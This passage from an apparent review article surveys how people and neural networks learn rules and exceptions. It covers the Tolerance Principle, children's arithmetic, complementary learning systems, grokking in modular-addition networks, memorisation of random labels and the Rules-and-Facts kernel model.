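Newer networks also differ from people. Some Spanish verbs use a special stem for "I" in the present tense and throughout the present subjunctive, as in "conozco" and "conozca" beside "conoces". *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) points out that neither sound nor meaning explains which forms share the stem. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares people with five versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 15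 invented verbs. People chose the stem that fitted the pattern 33% of the time. The networks chose it 43% to 49% of the time when a tenth of their training verbs had the pattern, but only 32% to 42% of the time when nine-tenths did, although one would expect more examples to help.

In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) produced a U-shape without changing the training mix. His network learned to predict the height of a wave, but on one short stretch the right answer was always 0.8 above the wave. In the main experiment, about 15% of the training examples came from this stretch. The network's answers there first rose to about 0.65 above the wave, then sank to 0.43 as it learned the wave better, and finally climbed towards 0.8. The dip was deepest when exceptions were rarest and almost disappeared when they made up 40% of the examples.

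This weakens one of Pinker and Prince's objections, since a network can regress without a sudden increase in regular examples. But one of the four curves Sabatelli tried produced no real dip, and he doesn't settle why. His exceptions were also easier to learn than "went", because they lay next to each other and were all off by the same amount. In the Rules-and-Facts model, a mathematical treatment of the same mixture of rule and exceptions, the exceptions are random.

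### How many exceptions can a rule have?

Children know "sang" and "rang", but they turn "add -ed" into a general rule and not "change -ing to -ang". The linguist Charles Yang explains this with the Tolerance Principle. Under this principle, a learner adopts a rule that might cover N items only if at most N / ln N of them are exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. This allows about 4 exceptions among 10 items, 22 among 100 and 145 among 1,000. The permitted share falls from 43% to 14%, so a learner with a small vocabulary can adopt a rule with a larger share of exceptions.

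Yang derives the limit from the time it takes to find a word. He assumes that people search memory one word at a time, starting with the most common. He also assumes that the second most common word comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a learner knows ten verbs and has no rule, the average search takes 10 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10), or about 3.4 steps.

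With a rule, the learner lists only the exceptions, but must check the whole list before treating a verb as regular. If four of the ten verbs are exceptions, each of the six regular verbs takes four steps and the exceptions take about 1.9 on average. The average across all ten is 3.2 steps, which is quicker than memorising every verb. With five exceptions the average rises to 3.6, and memorising every verb is quicker. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) gives N / ln N as the approximate number of exceptions, for large N, beyond which the rule no longer saves time.

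The principle fits English well. In about five million words spoken to children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense. A rule covering that many verbs can have at most 147 exceptions, and the "-ed" rule had 127. The same speech contained eight verbs ending in "-ing", so an "-ang" rule for them could have at most three exceptions, but five of the verbs, including "bring" and "swing", don't follow it.

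*How Wide the Divide?* describes how Yang's account would also explain U-shaped learning. At first children memorise all their verbs, regular and irregular, and make few mistakes. Once they know enough regular verbs, they adopt the rule and start saying "eated". The explanation requires irregular verbs to make up a larger share of a child's early vocabulary than of her later one. Rumelhart and McClelland had assumed this too, and Pinker and Prince disputed it.

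Schuler and colleagues tested the principle on 15 children aged five to eight, using nine invented nouns. Under the principle, a rule for nine nouns can have at most 4.1 exceptions. Some children heard five nouns that took the plural marker "ka" and four that each took a different marker. When they met new nouns, they used "ka" 91.7% of the time. Other children heard three nouns with "ka" and six exceptions, and they used "ka" for new nouns only 16.9% of the time. Adults who learned the same two languages differed much less, using "ka" 65% of the time after the first and 52% after the second.

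But the children might have followed the majority, since "ka" went with most of the nouns in the first language and a minority in the second. *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* (Shi and Emond, 2023) ruled this out by keeping the rule in the majority throughout. In that study, 48 infants aged 14 months heard sentences in Russian, which was new to them. Each example that followed the rule was a three-word sentence, followed by the same sentence with two words swapped. Exceptions had no swapped version. There were 16 examples, so the limit was 5.8 exceptions. Infants who heard 11 rule-following examples and five exceptions could later tell new sentences that followed the rule from ones that broke it, as measured by how long they looked at a screen. Infants who heard ten and six showed no sign of doing so. That is a striking result for a difference of one example, but with so few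 infants, the test may have missed some learning.

However, *Intolerant Data* reports a test of the original derivation on recorded speech from eight children, and the speech of seven contradicted it. Yang (2023), replying to a different critic, said he had never treated frequency as the only factor in whether a rule spreads.

The principle also counts only how many different words follow a rule, not how often each one occurs. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught 100 adults an invented language with two plural endings. In one group, each ending went with four nouns. Each ending therefore had four exceptions among eight nouns, just over the limit of 3.8, so under the principle neither should have become a rule. But people slightly favoured the ending that had appeared with more rare nouns.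 This is a problem for the principle as a general account of learning, but perhaps a smaller one for its account of children, since Schuler's adults didn't follow the limit either.

Networks don't seem to have this sharp limit. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained many copies of a small language model on a word-order rule with different numbers of exceptions. Accuracy did not fall significantly at N / ln N, and the model often learned the rule with more exceptions than the principle allows. It also needed far more examples than the infants. With ten passes through the data, it learned nothing from 1,000 sentences and began to learn only with 2,000.

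### When a method needs stored answers

Robert Siegler studied how children learn the single-digit sums that school addition relies on. Earlier researchers had timed children and concluded that they usually start from the larger number and count on, solving 3 + 5 by counting "six, seven, eight". In 1987 Siegler asked children from kindergarten to second grade how they had solved each problem. They reported counting on from the larger number only 36% of the time. They remembered the answer about as often, and at other times they counted everything from one, split the problem into easier parts or guessed.

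Siegler and Jeff Shrager had already proposed how counting turns into remembering. Each time a child answers a problem, the link in memory between that problem and her answer gets stronger. She rarely miscounts 2 + 1, so "three" soon has a strong link and no serious rivals. With 4 + 5 she sometimes reaches eight or ten, and the links spread over several answers. When she meets a problem, she first tries to remember the answer. If no link is strong enough, she counts. Her method thus builds up the store of answers, and she keeps using it for the problems where her memory is unreliable. (These answers aren't facts in the strict sense used here, because she could still work them out.)

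Many educators believe that remembering these answers frees attention for harder thinking. A pupil simplifying 42/56, for example, may understand that she can divide the top and bottom by the same number. If she knows that 42 is 6 × 7 and 56 is 8 × 7, she can cancel the sevens straight away to get 6/8, then 3/4. But if she has to work out the products by repeated addition, she may lose track of why she wanted them.

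Experiments support the first half of the claim, that recalling an answer takes less attention than calculating it. Imbo and Vandierendonck (2007) gave adults simple sums while a second task occupied their attention. The second task interfered with recall, but it interfered more with calculation. It is harder to show that people then reason better with the attention they save, partly because people who are good at mathematics also tend to have learned their tables. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue much more broadly that people who look things up instead of remembering them build weaker mental frameworks for thinking. They also connect a shift away from memorisation with falling IQ scores in several rich countries, but this is speculative because much else changed in those countries over the same period.

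### A fast learner and a slow one

Memorising single cases quickly can damage what a network has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums involving 1, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums involving 2. As it learned the second set, it rapidly stopped getting the first set right. A network uses the same weights to produce many different answers, so changing them enough to fix one new answer quickly will also change answers that were already right.

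McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids this by having two learning systems, an idea known as complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, stores individual experiences quickly. It uses largely separate groups of cells for different experiences, so a new memory does little damage to an old one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from many experiences. Each experience changes the cortex's connections only slightly, so accidental details tend to cancel out and shared features build up.

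McClelland and his colleagues took a network that had learned about various animals and plants and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but retained what it had learned before. They suggested that the hippocampus provides this mixture by replaying stored experiences to the cortex, especially during sleep. The theory also explains why people with a damaged hippocampus struggle to form new memories of events but often keep much older ones.

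This theory separates fast learning in the hippocampus from slow learning in the cortex, whereas Pinker and Prince separated regular verbs from irregular ones. The hippocampus stores a child's first encounters with both "went" and "walked", and the cortex eventually learns both forms. A person could have both learning systems and still handle all verbs in one network in the cortex.

One later change to the theory is that the cortex can learn quickly if new information fits what it already knows. Dorothy Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks teaching rats which flavour of food was in which place. The rats could then learn new flavour-place pairs in a single trial, and they still remembered them after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. McClelland showed in 2013 that his kind of network does something similar. It could quickly learn a new bird that resembled the familiar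 ones, with little damage to what it already knew, but it still needed slow, mixed training to learn the penguin.

Replay also seems to be selective. In a 2016 revision, Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland proposed that the hippocampus preferentially replays rewarding or surprising experiences. Oakley and colleagues describe recordings from mice that fit this idea. In those recordings, bursts of activity after a reward marked the experiences that the hippocampus later replayed during sleep. The revision also proposed that the hippocampus contributes to generalisation. For example, someone who has seen a woman walking a dog, and later a man walking the same dog, can recall both occasions together and infer that the two people are connected.

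The original theory left open how much of a memory the cortex should eventually take over. Weinan Sun and colleagues (2023) argued that copying everything would make the cortex worse at predicting new events, because it would learn to reproduce the accidental details of past ones. They proposed that the brain transfers a memory to the cortex only to the extent that this improves generalisation. If they are right, the predictable part of an experience moves to the cortex, and the arbitrary part may depend on the hippocampus for as long as the person remembers it.

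## How can training on examples turn a lookup table into a rule?

Training can turn a lookup table into a rule when the rule needs smaller weights than the table and something in the training favours small weights. Researchers have followed this change in small neural networks that learn clock arithmetic. These networks memorise their training examples quickly, get most new examples wrong for a long time, and then get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

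The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime number p, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the count goes back to 0 after 6, so 3 + 5 is 1. With p = 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and the full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest.

### Nearly a million steps

Power, Burda and colleagues reported the first examples in *Grokking* (2022). In their most dramatic case, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). It showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on the other half of the table took nearly a million steps to catch up. Anyone who had stopped training after 50,000 steps would have concluded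 that the network could only memorise.

The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. It could only infer such relationships from how the symbols combined in the training entries. Power and her colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks trained on about 25% to 30% of the entries in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% made the median wait 40% to 50% longer. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Grokking therefore happens when there are just enough examples to find the rule.

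### The decoded algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the table, or about 3,830 pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training pairs. The researchers then examined the weights and found that the network adds numbers by adding angles.

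When p = 7, for example, the seven numbers sit around a circle, each a seventh of a turn past the one before. The number 3 is then at 154° and 5 is at 257°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5.

The network now needs the sum of the two angles, but it has only their cosines and sines. Two identities from school trigonometry solve this problem:

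cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3 and 5 they give 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51°, the position of the number 1. The angles add up to 411°, but that is a full turn plus 51°, so wrapping round needs no extra step.

Finally, the network uses another identity of the same kind to turn the previous step's result into a score for each candidate answer c. The score is cos(2π(a + b − c)/p), where a and b are the numbers to be added. The right answer scores 1, and the others score lower the further they are from it around the circle.

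| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 5 modulo 7 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, this method would barely work. The right answer would score 1, but the answers on either side of it would score 0.998. A small error in the network's arithmetic could give one of them the highest score, and the network would need very large weights to magnify the gap.

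The network avoids this by using several circles. On circle k, each number is k places further on than the one before, so neighbouring numbers can end up far apart. The score for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over all the circles. The values of k are called frequencies, and the network that Nanda and his colleagues decoded used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. If all five circles count equally, the answers next to it score about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

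This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. But a network can contain a pattern that it doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on this one. When they removed the five key frequencies from the outputs, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the error on test pairs fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the outputs slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with the simple formulas those units seemed to compute, and accuracy didn't change. This is unusually strong evidence that a network uses a particular method.

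### What happens during the wait

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and his colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the key frequencies from each version and checked how well it still did on the training pairs. Removing them badly damages the rule but does little harm to a memorised table, which is spread over all the frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its test performance stayed poor, but removing the key frequencies harmed its performance more and more, even on pairs it had already memorised. The network was gradually replacing its table with the rule. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the remains of the table disappeared, and test accuracy rose rapidly. The sudden improvement therefore came when the network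 discarded the table, after it had built the rule.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the circles come from, using a simpler network with p = 23. Each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. They all grow during training, but the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest, until it dominates. Which frequency a unit ends up with therefore depends largely on its random starting weights. Each unit alone gives a distorted answer, but the distortions mostly cancel when the network adds up many units with different frequencies and starting angles.

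He and his colleagues also divide the late improvement into two stages. In the first, the network is still strengthening its best frequencies while the pressure towards small weights removes the others, and the test error drops steeply. In the second, only the pressure towards small weights matters, and it slowly removes what is left.

They also noticed that test scores can be misleading. By the end of memorisation, the network also got test pairs right if it had trained on the same two numbers in the opposite order, but it failed on pairs that were new in both orders. This network first adds its two inputs together, so it treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically, and memorising the answer for one order also gives it the answer for the other. A test set that includes reversed training pairs will make a network that has only memorised look as if it has begun to generalise.

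### Why the rule replaces the table

The pressure towards small weights usually comes from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Useful weights don't shrink to zero because training on the examples keeps restoring them.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay favours the rule. A network that already gets every training pair right can still reduce its measured error by becoming more confident, which means giving the right answer a bigger lead over the others. That requires larger weights, but weight decay pushes weights down. The best compromise is to rely on whichever circuit produces the most confidence for a given size of weights, which they call the more efficient circuit.

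A lookup table becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store something for each extra pair. A rule that already gives the right answer to a new pair doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the rule becomes more efficient than the table. The same trade-off arises when some of the training answers are wrong, since the rule can't produce those answers.

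To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which had no rule to find and had to be memorised. The more pairs these networks had to learn, the larger the weights they needed to reach the same confidence. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rule needed weights of the same size however many pairs they had trained on.

The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, in which a network that has already found the rule goes back to a lookup table if its training continues on too few examples. Varma and his colleagues took networks that had reached 100% test accuracy and trained them further on a small part of the same table. Below a certain number of pairs, test accuracy fell almost to zero. In the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989, new sums displaced old ones, but these networks lost the rule merely because most of the examples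 had been removed. As the theory predicted, the number of pairs at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

Near the critical amount, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and his colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical amount. At least six finished with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes and then generalised completely. These results support the theory less strongly than the others do, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but didn't require them.

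A network can learn a rule later than a lookup table even when the rule is more efficient, because it learns the table faster. Varma and his colleagues show in a simplified model that the delay disappears if both develop at the same speed, but they don't know why the rule develops more slowly in real networks.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation either. The million-step network that Power and her colleagues trained grokked without it, but Nanda and his colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some similar restraint. Varma and his colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient solutions, but less strongly than weight decay does.

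Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of the weights, because a network can fit its training examples with weights of many sizes but generalises well only within a narrower range. They used this idea to remove the delay from arithmetic tasks. Grokking isn't specific to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other statistical methods, and suggest it can occur wherever a search for solutions takes account of both error and complexity.

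### How long it takes, and whether it happens at all

If weight decay causes the change, it should be possible to predict the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay is proportional to

ln(S_table / S_rule) / (learning rate × weight decay)

S_table is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised the data, S_rule is the same sum when it has found the rule, and the learning rate sets the size of each training step. The idea is that the weights shrink by a fixed fraction per step until they are small enough for the rule. If they shrink by a thousandth per step and the logarithm is 2, the delay should be about 2,000 steps. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

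The delays in the group's 293 training runs followed this pattern closely, but forecasts of a particular network's delay, made when it memorised the examples, were wrong by about 35% on average. With no weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay, so it doesn't cover Power's most famous example.

Some networks never grok. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) repeated each experiment many times with a tiny language model of 11,856 weights. On a task that combined four digits by multiplication and addition modulo 10, the model failed in all ten runs when trained on about 8% of the possible examples and succeeded in all ten when trained on 30%. On another test, the right amount of weight decay raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, and too much reduced it to zero.

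Even rounding errors could change the result. Ootani varied the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers. The outcome switched between success and failure in 49 of 300 paired runs, though the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a network can or can't learn a rule. Ootani counted 70% accuracy as success and used an unusually small model, so larger networks may be more stable.

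The training method matters too. Truong and colleagues report that plain gradient descent, the simplest way of adjusting weights, failed at settings where AdamW, a widely used alternative, reliably led to grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compares many training methods on addition modulo 31. Every method that led to grokking produced the same kind of circular algorithm, but the number of units it used varied. The network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in one layer under standard training, and about 254 when every unit received an equally strong learning signal.

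### Is the rule a principle?

The decoded network has a principle in the sense used here. It was trained on about 3,830 pairs and can answer the other 8,900 or so by a procedure that researchers have traced and disrupted. But high test accuracy doesn't establish that another network uses the same procedure.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two quite different circular methods in networks trained on addition modulo 59. One, which they call the Clock, is the method that Nanda decoded. The other, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and gets the answer from its direction. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so this direction can stand for the answer 4.

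The Pizza, unlike the Clock, has trouble adding numbers that sit opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With a prime modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

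Small changes to the design or the random starting weights could switch a network from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others didn't arrange the numbers in a circle at all. Ootani's model didn't use a circle either, though its outputs had a repeating pattern. All these methods can solve new cases, so they are principles by the definition used here, but damage to the network would make them fail in different ways.

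The principle is also very narrow. The network has one input symbol for each number from 0 to 112, so it can't be given 113 + 5. It also can't be given 3 + 5 modulo 7, because it has no input for the modulus. A child who can add hours on a clock can also add them for a planet with a 20-hour day. Every test pair comes from the same table as the training pairs, so all the tests are in-distribution.

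The network learns the structure of a table that the researchers call "addition", and nothing about numbers as quantities. Power and her colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p has the same structure as adding numbers modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. Modulo 5, for instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2, so multiplying them amounts to adding the exponents modulo 4. The symbols the network sees are arbitrary, so they don't indicate which of the two operations it is learning.

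Transfer is also limited. A person who understood the circular method could subtract immediately by turning backwards, but the networks that Sager and his colleagues trained on addition needed further training on subtraction examples. Networks with smaller circuits adapted about twice as fast as those that used nearly every unit, largely because they had spare units for the new task.

Networks seem unable to learn some simple rules. Power and colleagues also tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Even with 95% of the table to learn from, the network only memorised the training entries within the time allowed. It did learn an operation that divides if y is odd and subtracts if y is even. A rule that a person can write in one line is not necessarily one that a network can easily build from its own parts.

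### Larger models

Liu and colleagues produced grokking beyond arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules. They had to induce it deliberately, and according to Varma and colleagues they did so by starting the networks with very large weights. This shows that grokking can happen with realistic data but not that it normally does.

Varma and colleagues mention two findings that may be related. Olsson and colleagues observed a sudden change during the training of language models, when circuits formed that let a model learn from examples in its prompt. Singh and colleagues found that this kind of learning later faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Varma and colleagues suggest that these circuits are efficient general procedures, which weight decay preserves as it does the addition rule, but they didn't test this.

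They also give a reason not to expect a sudden jump in large models. In modular addition, the network can form a table, which develops quickly but is inefficient, or a rule, which develops slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop. If so, rules could replace memorised answers at many different times, and the model's overall score would rise smoothly. The large amount of training data is another reason not to expect a jump, since the delay in the small networks shrank or vanished when they had plenty of examples.

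Such changes would be hard to detect by examining a network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely tracked a circuit as it forms. They first had to decode the finished circuit and then look for it in earlier versions of the network. That took Nanda and his colleagues a great deal of manual work, even for a network with one layer and one task.

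## Can one network learn a rule and store exceptions at the same time?

One network can learn a rule well enough to answer new cases and also store exceptions to it, if it has many more weights than the rule alone needs. Whether it keeps the exceptions depends largely on how strongly training pushes it towards small weights. In the clock-arithmetic networks, that pressure removed the table of stored answers, which the rule had made unnecessary. But a network that loses real exceptions, such as "went" as the past tense of "go", gets those cases wrong.

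### Networks that can memorise anything

According to an older theory of learning, a model that is too limited to fit arbitrary answers must find some regularity in its training examples, so it should generalise, doing about as well on new examples. The theory gives no such guarantee for a model that can fit any set of answers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that successful image-recognition networks can fit almost any set of answers.

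They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each of the 50,000 training photographs a random class. A network with 1.6 million weights learned all of these labels, but it scored 9.8% on test photographs, about the same as guessing. When they trained the same network on the correct labels, it again learned all of them, and it also classified 86% of the test photographs correctly. Another network learned 95% of more than a million random labels across 1,000 categories.

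So the ability to memorise everything did not stop the network from generalising. Weight decay doesn't explain this, since adding it raised the test score only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that this doesn't contradict the older theory, which only limits how badly a model can do on new cases. The networks do much better than the theory guarantees. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle.

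Zhang and his colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks were therefore learning whatever regularity remained while memorising the random labels.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real data with how they learn noise. They trained a network 100 times, each time starting from different random weights and making a single pass through the examples. With real images, the network got some right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run, which suggests that it was learning patterns that some images fit better than others. When the images were pure noise, all were about equally hard. Adding more examples also slowed training much more on noise than on real images.

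Arpit and his colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise later. They also found that when some of the training images of handwritten digits were noise, larger networks did better on new digits. They suggested that a larger network has room to store the noise without disturbing what it has learned about real digits. But they saw no such benefit with random labels on CIFAR-10.

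### Why rare cases are worth memorising

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner may have to memorise some examples to get the best accuracy on new ones, because real data usually contain a few common kinds of example and many rare kinds. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 photographs of birds, and 500 of them each show a species that appears nowhere else in the collection. If each of those species accounts for one in 10,000 future photographs, together they account for 5%. The network's only chance of getting these right is to remember the one example it has seen of each species.

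Some of the 500 may be common birds with the wrong label, and the network can't distinguish these from the rare species. Memorising a wrong label causes few errors, because it affects only new photographs that closely resemble the mislabelled one. If the network ignores a rare species, it gets that species wrong every time. It is therefore most accurate when it memorises all 500. If the rare species accounted for 0.1% of future photographs instead of 5%, memorising them would hardly matter.

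Memorising, in Feldman's sense, is broader than filling in a lookup table, because a stored photograph of a rare bird also helps a network recognise the species in other photographs. Memorising an exception can also protect a general pattern. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that a network that changed its general pattern for birds to fit the penguin might do worse on other birds.

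### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this mixture mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their model, each example is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For example, if the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the numbers are 1, 3 and −1, the total is 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the output is −1.

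The rule determines the answers to a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples. The remaining fraction ε are the facts, and each one's answer is decided by a coin toss. The learner is given every example and its answer, but not the rule's weights or which answers came from a coin toss.

Farné and his colleagues score the learner in two ways:

- The generalisation error is the share of new examples on which the learner disagrees with the rule.
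- The memorisation error is the share of the facts in the training set that the learner gets wrong.

Guessing gives a generalisation error and a memorisation error of 0.5 each. A learner that knew the rule perfectly and nothing else would have a generalisation error of 0 and a memorisation error of 0.5, because half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance.

For the same reason, the training set looks exactly as if someone had flipped a share ε/2 of the rule's answers by mistake. If ε is 0.1, 5% of the answers contradict the rule. Nothing in the data indicates whether these are errors or facts, so the learner can't treat them differently. The two cases differ only in how the learner is scored. Most earlier research on noisy labels counted only the generalisation error, so a learner wasn't penalised for ignoring the answers that contradict the rule, whereas here it must also reproduce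 them.

### Why a linear model has to choose

The simplest learner has the same form as the rule, with one weight for each of the d numbers. It uses the same weights for every example, so changing them to store a fact that contradicts the rule also moves its answers to new examples away from the rule.

The parameter λ controls this trade-off by penalising large weights, much as weight decay does. When λ is close to zero, the linear model recalls as many facts as it can. Its generalisation error is lowest at a larger λ, where it recalls fewer. In the cases Farné and his colleagues plot, no value of λ makes both the recall error and the generalisation error reasonably low.

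### How a kernel model does both

A kernel model answers a new example by scoring its similarity to every training example, multiplying each score by a learned weight, and adding up the results. A neural network behaves like this if it is extremely wide and its first layer is random and never changes. Farné and his colleagues chose kernel models because they are among the simplest models that have spare capacity and can still be analysed mathematically.

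The score depends on ρ, which measures how alike two examples are. An example compared with itself has ρ = 1, while two unrelated examples have a ρ close to 0. For the purposes of the theory, every kernel that Farné and his colleagues consider is equivalent to one of the form

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

The number μ₁ sets the size of the part that learns the rule, and μ⋆ sets the size of the part that stores facts. To see why, suppose each example has 10,000 numbers. Two unrelated examples then typically have a ρ of about 0.01 or −0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. With 22,000 training examples, the values of ρ can add up to about 1, which is enough to affect the answer to a new example, while the values of ρ² add up to only a few hundredths.

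But when the input is a training example, comparing it with itself gives ρ = ρ² = 1. The ρ² part can therefore store a correction for each training example while barely affecting new ones. The linear model has no ρ² part because its μ⋆ is zero.

A kernel can also have too much storage. If μ⋆ is very large, the model fits each training answer separately and learns less of the rule. With square loss, which penalises the learner by the square of the gap between its output and the right answer, Farné and his colleagues found the λ that gives the lowest generalisation error:

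λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

If this comes out negative, the best λ is as close to zero as possible. In the formula, λ and μ⋆² can replace each other. Both keep the part of the network that learns the rule from fitting every exception, but λ leaves some exceptions unlearned, while μ⋆² lets the network store them elsewhere.

If ε = 0.1 and there are two rule-following examples for each of the rule's weights (α(1 − ε) = 2, where α is the total number of training examples divided by d), the bracketed part of the formula is 0.94. The best λ then falls to zero exactly when μ⋆² is 0.94 times μ₁², so μ⋆² and μ₁² should be almost equal.

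| Size of the storage part | Lowest generalisation error | Facts recalled at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| μ⋆² below 0.94 μ₁² (including the linear model) | 0.2084 | Some lost |
| μ⋆² equal to 0.94 μ₁² | 0.2084 | All |
| μ⋆² above 0.94 μ₁² | Above 0.2084 | All |

A suitable kernel can therefore recall every fact and still learn the rule as well as any kernel can with square loss. An error of 0.2084 means getting about one new example in five wrong, mostly because there are so few examples. Even an ideal learner that knew how the data were made, but not the rule's weights, would have an error of 0.2008. Hinge loss, another common way of penalising errors, can lower the error to about 0.203, but a kernel that recalls every fact can't reach the lowest error that other kernels achieve with hinge loss.

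The right balance depends on ε, which isn't known in advance. If half of the answers are facts, μ⋆² should be more than five times μ₁².

Kernels also fall further behind the ideal learner, in relative terms, as data increases. The ideal learner's error eventually shrinks in proportion to α^−1, but with square loss every kernel's error shrinks only in proportion to α^−1/2, whatever the value of λ. A hundred times more data would cut the ideal learner's error to a hundredth and the kernel's to a tenth. Numerical results suggest that hinge loss has the same limit. The ideal learner's task is easier because it doesn't have to recall the facts. Farné and his colleagues don't know whether any network could match its rate while also recalling them.

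### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Kernel models don't learn their own features, so Farné and his colleagues also tried networks that do. They built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, labeling cats +1, dogs −1, and each automobile +1 or −1 at random. Telling cats from dogs is the rule, and the automobiles' labels are the facts. Automobiles made up a fifth of the training photographs.

On these photographs, a standard kernel model behaved much as the theory predicts. One kernel setting gave the best results on new cats and dogs, but a different setting was best when the model also had to recall every automobile.

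The networks trained on 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 automobiles, with no penalty on large weights. Farné and his colleagues then froze every layer except the last, which they refitted with many values of λ. This showed whether a network could both follow the rule and store the facts using the features it had learned. For comparison, they did the same with a two-layer network whose features were random.

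With random features, the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the automobiles wrong. A trained two-layer network did better on both but still got some automobiles wrong. A trained four-layer network with about the same number of weights got all 1,228 automobiles right at the setting that gave its best score on new cats and dogs.

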